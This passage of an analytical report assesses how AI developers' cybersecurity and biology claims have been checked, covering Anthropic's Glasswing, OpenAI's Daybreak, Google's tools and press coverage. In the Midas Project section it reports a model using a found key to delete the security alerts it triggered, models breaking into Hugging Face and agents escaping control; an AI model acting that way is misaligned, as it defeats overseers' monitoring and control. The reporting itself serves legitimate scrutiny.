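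The formula assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. If both use similar AI models, they will tend to find the same flaws, which gives an advantage to whichever side searches first. The formula also treats the system as fixed, while real software gains new flaws with every release.

Trailing-edge organisations benefit when Microsoft or the Linux maintainers fix a flaw, if they install the update. Those fixes don't protect their own custom software or a badly configured server. The NCSC's description of cheap attacks on neglected systems fits Murphy and Stone's prediction, which they made before Mythos Preview existed. But the European Commission is not a small firm that attackers had never thought worth robbing, and the NCSC said only that the attacks had hit multiple sectors.

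#### Coordination and Lambert's second thoughts

*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that AI "will not automatically bolster defenders" and will do so only if governments, companies and non-profits act quickly together. CSIS wants money for open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities, roughly the organisations Murphy and Stone worry about. It expects a dangerous transition in which attackers move faster than defenders can under their old procedures, and notes that the best results for AI-enabled defence still come from pilots and controlled settings.

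This is plausible, but it makes claims of defensive benefit harder to test. A developer can credit coordination if attacks fall and say there wasn't enough of it if they rise, even if its model doesn't help.

In early autumn, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April as an open-weight model. By then, GLM-5.3, an open model he considered about as capable, had been available for over a month, and little had visibly changed.

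Critical flaws then emerged in widely used software, including the programming language PHP and the code-hosting product GitLab, in a run that some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his earlier post but admitted he was nervous about it. He now doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and difficult change in how the industry maintains software. He also described how Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox, though an attacker would still have to get people to visit the site.

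The original argument had two weaknesses that the reassessment doesn't fully address. A month with little sign of attacks is weak evidence, because proof of an attack usually takes much longer to surface. And GLM-5.3 arrived after months of patching at a record rate, whereas a leak in April would have come before anyone had patched the software. If GLM-5.3 led to little damage, that could mean either that Anthropic exaggerated the danger or that the head start worked.

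### A risk model with no improvement in defence

The most detailed attempt to put numbers on the attackers' side appeared in December 2025, before Mythos. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. For each, they multiplied four quantities:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

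They first used crime statistics, case studies and expert advice to estimate these for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. Then they estimated how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks in two security benchmarks, one of them BountyBench. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time increased the expected damage.

Murray and colleagues say that defenders can expect more successful attacks as AI improves, but only "in the absence of improvement to defenses", so their result covers only the attackers' side of the net effect. If AI doubled the number of attempts and made each 1.5 times as likely to succeed, damage would triple, other things being equal. Defenders would have to cut that higher chance of success by two-thirds to return damage to its original level, and the model doesn't estimate whether AI could help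 them do that.

The estimates are also rough. Nine human experts made estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, and language models acting as experts made them for the other scenarios. The models' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower than the humans'. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence by a large panel of experts, also treats the balance between attackers and defenders as uncertain.

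### How to measure the net effect

A better estimate needs a comparison group. Developers already limit access to their strongest models, so some organisations have to wait. If a lottery decided which of them got access first, those still waiting would be the comparison group.

Suppose 200 similar hospitals apply. Half of them get a restricted model in January and the rest in July. An outside team records how quickly each hospital installs important patches, how many weaknesses a hired tester can exploit, and how many serious breaches occur. The results for breaches might look like this:

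| Serious breaches per 100 hospitals | July to December, before access | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Access from January | 4 | 5 |
| Access from July | 4 | 8 |

The hospitals with the model had three fewer breaches than the hospitals still waiting for it. Attackers had become more dangerous, and access to the model offset most, but not all, of the resulting increase in breaches. Because breaches still rose at the hospitals with the model, a simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly suggest that it did harm.

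Those three breaches are the benefit of access, not the model's net effect. Attackers may have improved partly because of the restricted model, for example by studying the patches it led to. Suppose that without the model, every 100 hospitals would have had 7 breaches. The model then prevents 2 breaches per 100 hospitals with access and adds 1 per 100 without access. With 100 hospitals in each group, there is one breach fewer overall. But if only 100 of 1,000 hospitals have access, they avoid 2 breaches while the other 900 suffer 9 more, so the model does more harm than good when so few can use it.

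The lottery can't be used to estimate that figure of 7, because attackers' improvements affect both groups. That requires a second comparison, between software projects. A developer with a long queue of projects to scan could choose the order at random and track attacks on each project's users. Users of the projects scanned first should suffer fewer attacks if patches mostly protect people, and more, at least for a while, if patches mostly show attackers where the flaws are. Only the scanning order should be random, since delaying the report of a serious flaw for the sake of an experiment would be indefensible.

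Breaches are rare, so the hospital study would be hard to run at a useful size. If 5% of organisations suffer a serious breach in a year, reliably detecting a fall to 2.5% would take about 900 organisations in each group, and detecting a fall to 4% would take nearly 7,000. Smaller studies would have to rely on patch times and testers' results, which change sooner but don't always predict break-ins.

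The two groups would also affect each other. When a hospital with the model reports a flaw in shared software, the fix also protects the hospitals still waiting for the model, so the study would underestimate the benefit. Attackers who give up on a well-defended hospital may attack one of the others instead, which would make the study overestimate the benefit. A hospital with better tools may also notice breaches it would have missed before, so investigators who don't know which hospitals have the model would need to look for breaches in the same way at all of them.

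Two plans could help measure the net effect. CSIS has proposed a national system for tracking breaches in the United States, which could provide data on outcomes if it recorded how attackers got in and whether they used AI. Britain has allocated £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents that will run inside organisations across the country. The organisations are unlikely to all receive the agents at once, so the NCSC could randomise the order and compare those that have the agents with those still waiting, at little extra cost.

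## How have claims by OpenAI and Google, and claims about biology, been judged?

Most of the criticisms of Anthropic also apply to OpenAI, and some apply to Google, although outsiders have examined both companies' results less closely than Anthropic's. Claims about biology are much harder to judge, because nobody can count prevented outbreaks the way software projects count repaired flaws.

### OpenAI's case for vetted access

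OpenAI makes much the same argument as Anthropic, that attackers will soon have strong models and defenders need them first. The two companies differ over who should get access. Anthropic chose its first partners itself, while OpenAI lets people and organisations apply, checks their identity and requires them to attest that their work is authorised. In May, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work. The company's wider programme, Daybreak, offers defenders $1 billion in credits, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* page. That is ten times what Anthropic committed at Glasswing's launch.

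OpenAI split access to Daybreak into two levels in August, as described in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue removes the filters that stop general models from answering many security questions. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber.

In its August announcement, OpenAI reported how often its models complied with its own set of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied 95.0% of the time and GPT-5.5-Cyber 57.3%. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol complied 2.0% of the time, even under Daybreak Blue. One sample request was for a tool that gets past a Mac's password store and decrypts Chrome's cookies, which would be as useful to a thief as to a security tester. A model that complies more often helps defenders only if the vetting keeps attackers out, and OpenAI gave no figures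 on how well the vetting works.

GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's test of finding flaws and writing them up. OpenAI thinks this is because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. Stenberg wants shorter reports for curl, so the test may have penalised something maintainers value.

Only one of the real flaws in the announcement has a CVE number that outsiders can check. GPT-5.6-Cyber found two flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. In the first, CVE-2026-15903, V8's compiler skipped a safety check when converting values to whole numbers. An attacker could use this to produce an unexpectedly large number, and then use that number to read or overwrite memory. The second flaw let an attacker escape V8's protective sandbox. Google fixed CVE-2026-15903, which is good evidence that it was real.

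In the announcement, OpenAI also claimed over 400 flaws in "a popular operating system kernel", at least five in a mobile operating system and three critical ones in a database, all unnamed. Anthropic's launch had the same weakness, but Anthropic at least publishes hashes of its open-source findings, while OpenAI's announcement has no equivalent. OpenAI also launched the model before publishing its system card, the report in which it normally describes a model's safety tests.

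### Patch the Planet

OpenAI's open-source programme, Patch the Planet, is better documented. OpenAI runs it with Trail of Bits, whose engineers spend a week on each project and write patches as well as reports. OpenAI says the engineers review every security issue by hand first, because frontier models still produce many false positives. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 proposed code changes to 19 projects in the first week, 37 of which maintainers had accepted. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, wrote and merged eight fixes of their own within hours of receiving the reports.

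Trail of Bits later counted 2,055 reported issues, and its engineers had written patches for 679 of them. The other two thirds had no patch, even though the programme advertises "patches, not just findings". Trail of Bits labels the 2,055 issues "reported + confirmed", but some may have been rejected, because the totals on its issue list include reports that were closed during triage.

The issue list gives each report's project, title and severity, which makes it far easier to inspect than the hashes in Anthropic's ledger. But it has some familiar problems, as the many entries about Scapy, a tool for creating and reading network traffic, show. Dozens of these describe an unusual or incomplete message that makes Scapy stop recording. In two entries, a short OpenFlow value stops the recording. In another pair on Trail of Bits' list, 101 MySQL packets stop it, but one entry is rated high severity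 and the other medium. The entries may have different causes, but a reader can't assume that each is a separate flaw or that the severity ratings are consistent.

Trail of Bits is OpenAI's partner, so its praise for the models isn't an independent assessment. The nine maintainers it quotes are all favourable, which is to be expected on a page that invites other projects to apply. One maintainer's comment is still informative because it matches what Stenberg says about curl. The maintainer found that other AI reports are usually right about the bug but "almost always wrong about the security model of our project". Trail of Bits agrees that this is a general problem, writing that models rate everything critical unless someone gives them guidance. It got far fewer false positives for one cryptography project whose documentation explains what counts as a security flaw.

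The programme can't show how much of the benefit comes from OpenAI's models, because skilled engineers took part throughout. The nearest thing to a baseline is Trail of Bits' estimate for one task, building a set of automated tests for zlib, a very widely used compression library. GPT-5.5-Cyber took less than a day, and Trail of Bits thinks one of its specialists would have needed two to three weeks.

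### Independent results from curl and PHP

As with Glasswing, the totals reported for OpenAI's scanning tool, Codex Security, are much larger than its public results. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Launches Codex Security, Scanning 1.2 Million Code Commits* repeated the company's figures of 792 critical and more than 10,561 high-severity vulnerabilities from 30 days of testing. In its announcement, OpenAI reported 14 CVEs from its work with open-source projects. A company that fixes a flaw in its own private code has no reason to request a CVE, so dividing 14 by the larger totals would be as misleading as dividing Anthropic's fixes by its candidates.

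curl offers a better check, because its maintainers judge the reports themselves. Codex Security was one of the tools that Stenberg credited in May with improving curl, but by 24 August it had nothing left to report, and neither did Mythos. AISLE then found its six low-severity vulnerabilities. Fort calls this an unusually clean comparison, since Stenberg had published the empty results before AISLE ran its search.

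This comparison fairly shows that code can still have flaws when OpenAI's tool lists none. It's less useful for ranking the tools, because Codex Security had already helped remove many of the easier bugs. An earlier comparison is also hard to interpret. AISLE says it found 6 of the 18 vulnerabilities fixed in curl's record-breaking release and that researchers using OpenAI's models found one, but those researchers may have spent very little time looking.

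In October, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* post described an effort to repair two critical flaws in the programming language PHP. The security firm Calif found one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol. Another firm, Wiz, independently found and reported both, so PHP's users would probably have got the fix without OpenAI's model, though perhaps later. But The Next Web reported that the audits behind the discoveries used models from OpenAI and Google, so Wiz's findings don't show that people would have found the flaws without AI.

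When two teams find the same flaw at about the same time, an attacker might well find it too, which strengthens the case for repairing it quickly. OpenAI's most distinctive contribution may have been its coordination with Wiz, Cloudflare and others to prepare protections before the flaws became public.

Neither GPT-5.5's scores in the British government's hacking tests nor OpenAI's second place in the AI Safety Index is an assessment of Daybreak.

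### The Midas Project's allegation

Vetting users does not control what a model does by itself. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had neglected this problem when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as a "High" cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's safety framework forbids releasing such a model without safeguards, and that OpenAI had put several in place, including monitoring and trusted access. The Midas Project's complaint was about separate safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities.

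The allegation had legal weight because SB 53, a California law that had taken effect in January, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI denied any violation. The company said its framework required the extra safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for such autonomy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

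The model's system card partly supports both sides. The outside testing firm Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at 86% of its simulated network attacks but solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of longer, more complicated operations, which fits OpenAI's claim of limited autonomy. But OpenAI wrote that its own tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one test, the model found a key in a log file and used it to delete the security alerts it had set off.

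OpenAI was also more cautious about the model's hacking skills than about its autonomy. It treated the model as a High cyber risk because it couldn't rule out dangerous hacking skills, but it accepted indirect tests of autonomy as enough reason to go without the extra safeguards. This makes the Midas Project's objection reasonable, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its framework.

No regulator has publicly settled the allegation. In February, California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The dispute revived in July after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, quoted the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, arguing that these models clearly had long-range autonomy. They were newer models, though, so their behaviour can't show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in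 February.

Several experts also thought the models might have reached "Critical", the level at which OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development until it has adequate safeguards. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's question about this. In August, OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol was below that level, but the break-in had also involved a more capable, unreleased model.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company failed to follow its own internal policies and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quoted OpenAI's reply that the state was singling it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. The suit centres on the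 Hugging Face attack. Its title page cites unfair-competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53, so a ruling might leave the February allegation unresolved.

### Google's reports and patches

Google's two best-known tools in this field are Big Sleep, which looks for flaws, and CodeMender, which writes patches. In July 2025, Google said it believed Big Sleep had become the first AI agent to directly foil an attempt to exploit a flaw, which was an unusually strong claim. Google's staff had seen signs that attackers were preparing to use an unknown flaw in SQLite, a small database built into most phones and browsers, but couldn't tell which flaw it was. Big Sleep found a memory error, CVE-2025-6965, and SQLite's developers fixed it.

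If Google is right, this is much closer to evidence of a prevented attack than any count of flaws. Outsiders can confirm the flaw and the fix, but they can't confirm that attackers had planned to use the flaw, because Google kept that evidence private. SQLite's developers also describe the flaw as a risk only where attackers can already run their own database commands, which many applications don't allow.

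Open-source maintainers have been less impressed with how Google reports its findings. In autumn 2025, developers of FFmpeg complained on X about a Big Sleep report on the decoder for a video format from 1990s LucasArts games. They called such reports "CVE slop". They objected more broadly that one of the world's richest companies, which itself relies on FFmpeg, was sending volunteers work with a deadline but no patch or payment. Google normally publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it. Since July 2025, it has also publicly named the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, which can add to the pressure.

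People who defended Google replied that the format's age doesn't protect users. FFmpeg chooses a decoder automatically, so an attacker can send someone a file in a format that person has never heard of. That is a good argument for fixing the flaw, and FFmpeg did fix it, but it doesn't settle who should do the work, a question many maintainers also raise about Anthropic's reports.

In October 2025, Google said its CodeMender tool had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, and that Google researchers reviewed every patch before sending it. Google also said that checks CodeMender added to part of libwebp, an image library, would have stopped attackers from exploiting a 2023 flaw that was used to hack iPhones. Accepted patches are a better measure of how much a tool helps than raw findings are. But outsiders can't tell how much work CodeMender saved maintainers without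 knowing how many patches they rejected or had to rewrite. These episodes are more than a year old, so they are better evidence of how Google has treated maintainers than of what its current models can do.

### Can AI help prevent outbreaks?

Developers' claims about disease are much broader. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could make nearly all natural infectious diseases reliably preventable and treatable within five to ten years of its arrival. OpenAI wrote in June 2025 that AI could soon help design better vaccines, but warned that the same abilities could help someone make a biological weapon.

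Independent reviewers are more cautious. The International AI Safety Report 2026 cites a study that found attackers currently have the advantage. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the US National Academies saw promise in using AI to detect outbreaks and develop treatments, but stressed that much of this depended on better data. They also judged that no available AI tool could design a new virus. Within months, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of them worked. Such viruses might one day treat antibiotic-resistant infections, but the result shows how quickly risk assessments can become outdated.

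The trials so far have mostly tested whether AI helps people do harm. AISI's trial found that AI greatly helped novices write laboratory protocols. In the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 novices did physical lab work on tasks that modelled how to produce a virus from its genetic code. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of those with AI models and 6.6% of those with just the internet. That is about four people and five people, too few to show which group did better. But the result does suggest that good written instructions may not be enough in a laboratory, which would limit how much AI helps vaccine researchers as well as attackers.

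Progress in software is easy to measure because a patch is a finished product. Once it works on one computer, anyone can copy it to millions of others at almost no cost. A vaccine design still has to be tested in trials and manufactured, and then people have to accept the vaccine. The first year of COVID-19 shows how little faster design can matter. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome around 11 January 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine design two days later. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. An AI model that designed it instantly would have saved two days out of about eleven months. Such a model might save far more time with an unfamiliar virus, since Moderna's design relied on years of earlier research on coronaviruses.

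Secrecy is also a bigger obstacle in biology. Anthropic can publish the details of a software flaw once users have had time to install the patch, but a method for making a virus more dangerous may never be safe to publish. Outsiders therefore can't check each finding in a public catalogue like the CVE list. Counting outbreaks wouldn't help much either, because major ones are rare and have many causes.

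In biology, the closest equivalent to a software patch comes from Microsoft. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to spot requests for dangerous sequences. In a study published in *Science* in 2025, Microsoft researchers and their partners used AI to redesign 72 hazardous proteins into more than 70,000 variants, many of which the software missed. After its developers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work. The study measured a defence before and after a fix, but it relied on computer predictions of which variants would work, and an attacker could still look for a supplier that doesn't screen its orders.

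Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has had the best independent check of any AI tool in biology. In 2020, it won a blind contest in which entrants predicted structures that nobody had yet published. The contest confirmed that AlphaFold was accurate, which makes it useful to people who design drugs and vaccines, but preventing an outbreak takes several more steps.

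| Company and field | What it claims | What it has published | Who has checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, software | Restricted access gives defenders a head start | Dashboard, hashes, details of some flaws | Triage firms, maintainers and VulnCheck; government testers for attacking skill |
| OpenAI, software | Vetted access helps a wide range of defenders | Test scores, Trail of Bits' issue list, totals for unnamed products | Maintainers, for individual reports; government testers for attacking skill |
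| Google, software | Its tools find and repair flaws, and foiled one attack | Individual flaws and a count of accepted patches | Maintainers, for individual flaws; nobody outside for the foiled attack |
| Anthropic, biology | Powerful AI could prevent or treat nearly all natural infections | A forecast, and trials of harmful uplift | Outside testers, for dangerous abilities |
| OpenAI, biology | AI could help design better vaccines | Tests of dangerous abilities and safeguards | Outside testers, for dangerous abilities |
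| Google, biology | AlphaFold speeds up research on disease | More than 200 million predicted protein structures | A blind contest, for accuracy |

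## How have journalists handled the claims, and whose interests are involved?

Much of the early coverage repeated Anthropic's launch claims without checking them. Some trade outlets and independent writers started looking for evidence within about a week, but they made mistakes too. Nearly everyone who has publicly judged Glasswing, including the critics, has something to gain from the verdict.

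### April: alarm and the first checks

Thomas Friedman, who usually writes about geopolitics for the New York Times, called Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview a "terrifying warning sign". He wrote that if such a tool became widely available, every criminal and terrorist group could hack major infrastructure. AISI's test, published on 13 April, supported a much narrower claim about a simulated company network with no defenders.

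Officials reacted as fast as the press. Within six days of the launch, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had called in Wall Street chief executives to discuss the model, according to Davi Ottenheimer's critique *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, posted on flyingpenguin on 13 April. Three security organisations, the Cloud Security Alliance, SANS and OWASP, had also published an emergency briefing on becoming "Mythos-ready". Ottenheimer complained that the briefing treated the "thousands" of flaws as settled fact and repeated a 72% success rate at exploiting Firefox bugs.

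Ottenheimer found in Anthropic's system card that almost all of the 181 successful attempts relied on the same two bugs, and that without them the success rate fell from 72.4% to 4.4%. Ottenheimer argued that on the remaining bugs, Mythos Preview was indistinguishable from Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper Anthropic model. But Sonnet 4.6 had also picked out the two bugs and could not turn them into exploits. Mythos Preview was therefore clearly better at building exploits, although its successes involved little variety.

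Tom's Hardware first reported the thousands of flaws, then within days published an article calling Mythos "a sales pitch" and pointing out that the number rested on 198 manual reviews. Jericho (2026), a blogger who has long tracked exploited flaws, praised that article in *Anthropic, Mythos, and the Dark Reality No One Is Talking About*, but also objected that Anthropic had not said which scoring system it used for severity. The same flaw can be rated medium under one version of the standard scale and critical under another. Jericho still found AISI's result encouraging.

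Two trade publications then reported Garrity's attempt at an independent count. CSO Online published *Behind the Mythos hype, Glasswing has just one confirmed CVE* (2026) on 16 April, and a reader of that headline could easily have concluded that the programme had found only one flaw. The Register, in an article summarised on daily.dev, called the count guesswork. That was the better description, since the showcase flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux had no CVE numbers yet.

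### Newport's case for discounting company claims

In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport used Friedman's column to argue more broadly that readers should "almost entirely discount" what AI companies say about their products until someone independent has checked it. Opus 4.6 had already found hundreds of serious flaws, so the ability was not new. On a well-known security benchmark, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, which Newport called solid incremental progress. Those scores also mean that Mythos Preview failed about half as often as Opus 4.6.

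Newport's evidence was weaker than it appeared. He cited tests by Hugging Face's chief executive and by Stanislav Fort as separate findings, but a reader pointed out that the executive was describing Fort's experiment. Newport also cited Schneier's view that nobody needed Mythos to find these flaws, but Schneier had probably relied on Fort's company too. All three sources may therefore rest on one experiment, in which Fort gave the models the flawed code.

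His rule works well for claims that make a company look good. Anyone who applied it to everything a company says would also have to reject the 4.4% figure, which Anthropic published even though it undercut the company's headline number.

### June to November

Coverage didn't become steadily more critical. On 5 June, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) closely followed the company's announcement of new members. Three days later, Schneier complained that "so many press outlets have uncritically parroted Anthropic's claims" that people now took for granted that Mythos was better at finding flaws. He said this was "just not true".

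Schneier was right about articles like these, but he gave no data for his own claim. One of his readers objected that he could not make it without the details that Anthropic was withholding. In XBOW's test in May, Mythos Preview had also missed far fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, though that doesn't settle how it compared with rivals such as GPT-5.5.

By October, some of the security press had turned to the problem of fixing bugs. *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd, 2026) quoted outside experts on it. A favourable article, *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026), also quoted an outside expert, the security researcher Halvar Flake. He said that reducing the attack surface, the part of a program that an attacker can reach, is "the one thing that reliably works". His comment supports the method but doesn't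 confirm the 493 issues. The Next Web's browser title for the page called the issues "flaws", although code can be needlessly exposed without containing a flaw.

VulnCheck's November count prompted a burst of critical articles. DIGIT's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Excels at Finding Flaws. Fixes?* (2026) appeared a day after Poireault's. Poireault asked Anthropic for comment, but he made mistakes in favour of both sides. He wrote that Anthropic had reported almost 13% of the 5,276 relevant findings to maintainers, but the 4,866 he listed are 92% of them. He also described all 5,276 as "validated", although outside firms had never reviewed many of them.

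Cornelißen did the most useful check. He compared the numbers on Anthropic's dashboard with those in VulnCheck's article and found the higher count of fixes. Both pages were public, so other reporters could have done the same. At the end of the month, EconoTimes was still relaying Anthropic's figures in a one-minute article.

### Ottenheimer's conflict-of-interest argument

Ottenheimer argued in a brief for company boards, dated 8 June, that "the parties certifying the capability are the parties whose returns depend on it." In his account, Anthropic compensates its partners with free use of the model, the partners vouch for the model, and many of them profit if people believe them. Anthropic then expanded the programme and began preparing a stock-market listing before it had published the promised report.

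#### The money

Anthropic's announcement supports the claim about the pledge, since up to 96% of the pledge was credit for using Mythos Preview. Ottenheimer called the credits "funny tokens" in April. That phrase understates their value, because Carlini and colleagues searched OpenBSD for under $20,000, and $100 million in credits would pay for at least 5,000 searches of that size. But maintainers can't use credits to cover their living expenses while they fix the flaws. The credits also probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, which is the price it charges customers.

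The brief describes the recipients as about a dozen large firms. It leaves out the more than 40 other organisations that had access from the start.

#### The partners

The investment claim is true of at least five of the eleven named partners. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) gives the stakes the two companies would hold after the offering. At a valuation of $1 trillion, roughly what Ottenheimer cites, Google's stake would be worth about $137 billion. Ottenheimer also lists Cisco, whose investment arm joined a funding round in March 2025, and Nvidia, which agreed that November to invest up to $10 billion. He doesn't list Microsoft, which agreed at the same time to invest up to $5 billion.

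These stakes give the partners a reason to want a high share price but little control over what Anthropic says. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the public document for the offering, "strategic business partners" mainly hold a class of share with almost no voting rights. Some partners have other financial ties. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes debt that finances Anthropic's use of chips and reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets.

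Ottenheimer's point about banks is less certain. He cited reports that Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan were in talks to manage the offering. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley are listed first on the filing's cover, but of the three, only JPMorganChase was a named launch partner. His point about sales is easier to confirm. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco all sell security products, and customers who fear AI attacks may buy more of them.

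It is harder to show that these interests shaped what the partners said. In April, Ottenheimer complained that no partner had confirmed any specific finding, and the launch statements he quoted from Microsoft, Google and CrowdStrike name no flaw. Statements that vague are weak evidence even from someone with no stake. When partners did publish details, the details didn't always help Anthropic. Cisco, which had invested in Anthropic, wrote that its scanning method worked with any of six models, and Ottenheimer used that against Anthropic. Google also sells rival models, so it has a reason not to exaggerate Anthropic's lead.

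#### The timing

Ottenheimer's dates are right. Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential filing on 1 June, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported it the next day. Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing on 2 June, five weeks before the report was due on 6 July.

However, Anthropic had published its first update on 22 May, and the brief's main figures come from it. Ottenheimer is also wrong that Anthropic widened access "before any independent validation", because AISI and XBOW had both published tests by then. A reader had raised AISI's results under his April post, and Ottenheimer replied that they covered only undefended networks. That limits what the test can show, but it was still independent.

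The filing also fits poorly with the theory that Anthropic talks up danger to sell shares. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal business. Mowshowitz was mainly discussing the risk of losing control of AI, so Anthropic may still have thought the hacking story would attract investors.

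Ottenheimer's brief has some of the weaknesses he criticises in Anthropic. He bases its most prominent figure, 75 fixes out of 23,019 findings, on dividing fixes by candidate findings, as Poireault later did. In April, he had mocked Anthropic for publishing three documents that cite one another, but 15 of the brief's 33 sources are his own posts, and several entries for other people's tests refer to those posts.

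### The case for restricting the model

Willison acknowledged that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz. He still thought the caution was justified, because security experts he took seriously were already raising the alarm. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer, had said that AI-written reports used to be obvious rubbish but had recently begun to identify real bugs. But those reports came from people using models other than the restricted one. They support the view that AI bug-hunting had become powerful, but they also suggest that holding back one model could have only a limited effect.

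Anthropic lost sales by withholding Mythos Preview from most customers. It priced the model at five times as much as Opus 4.6. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's revenue was running at $30 billion a year. As an illustration, if a general release had added 5% to that for six months, the company would have earned another $750 million in revenue, about seven times what it pledged to Glasswing. The real loss would be smaller if Anthropic had too few chips to serve everyone, or if customers had switched from its other models.

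Limiting a model's release can also help its developer commercially. SANS, which helped publish the "Mythos-ready" briefing, has since written that the claim about the model "might also be exaggerated", and that describing a model as too risky for open release guarantees attention from security teams and investors. Anthropic could have lost sales in the spring by limiting the release and gained a higher valuation later. Outsiders can't tell which effect was larger, so the lost revenue is only modest evidence that the company was sincere.

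Anthropic's choice of launch partners is easier to defend than critics suggest. Jericho counted 1,341 known exploited vulnerabilities in products from Anthropic and these partners, or 19% of all those in VulnDB, a commercial database. Of the 1,341, 778 were in Microsoft's products. Jericho took this as a sign that the partners had neglected security, but it is also a good reason to give them a bug-finding tool early.

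Private disclosure is another point in Anthropic's favour. In flyingpenguin's *Cartel or Not?*, Ottenheimer argued that a sincere company would have reported the flaws quietly, waited for the fixes and then published the details. Anthropic did report them privately, and Schneier and Lie wrote on Schneier on Security in April that this was, in many respects, what researchers had long urged. But Anthropic departed from Ottenheimer's model by announcing the programme publicly before most of the fixes existed.

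By June, he was criticizing Anthropic for not publishing steps to reproduce its findings. That is a fair demand for flaws that users have already patched, but publishing the steps for unpatched flaws would help attackers.

His objection to private gatekeeping doesn't depend on whether the model is as good as Anthropic says. A company decided by itself which organisations would get a powerful security tool first, and no neutral body reviewed the choice. One of his readers thought "cartel" was too strong a word but agreed that the arrangement deserved scrutiny.

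### The critics' interests

VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and Garrity ended his September article by inviting readers to try the product. Cornelißen noted a similar pitch in November and wrote that it explains the sharp tone but doesn't make the numbers false. He also disclosed that his own site runs a competing search for flaws. VulnCheck's interest doesn't clearly favour one conclusion, because customers need help deciding which flaws to fix first if AI finds many dangerous ones, and which to ignore if most turn out to be harmless.

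AISLE has a more direct interest, because it profits if customers believe the system it sells matters more than the model inside. XBOW's interests are mixed, because it profits if customers think reading code isn't enough, but Anthropic also gave it early access. Its praise for the model's code audits is more persuasive because it also published results that Anthropic would not have advertised.

When people have an interest in a claim, their statements are weaker evidence for it, but they aren't evidence against it. Suppose a reader thinks a product claim is equally likely to be true or false. If the seller would make the claim 90% of the time when it is true and 80% of the time when it is false, hearing the seller make it raises the probability from 50% to 53%. If a neutral tester would confirm the claim 90% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false, the tester's confirmation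 raises the probability from 50% to 90%.

The best response is therefore to look at the data, which is possible for some criticisms and not for others.

| Criticism | Made by | What anyone can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Few of the reported flaws have a known fix | Garrity | Anthropic's dashboard and ledger |
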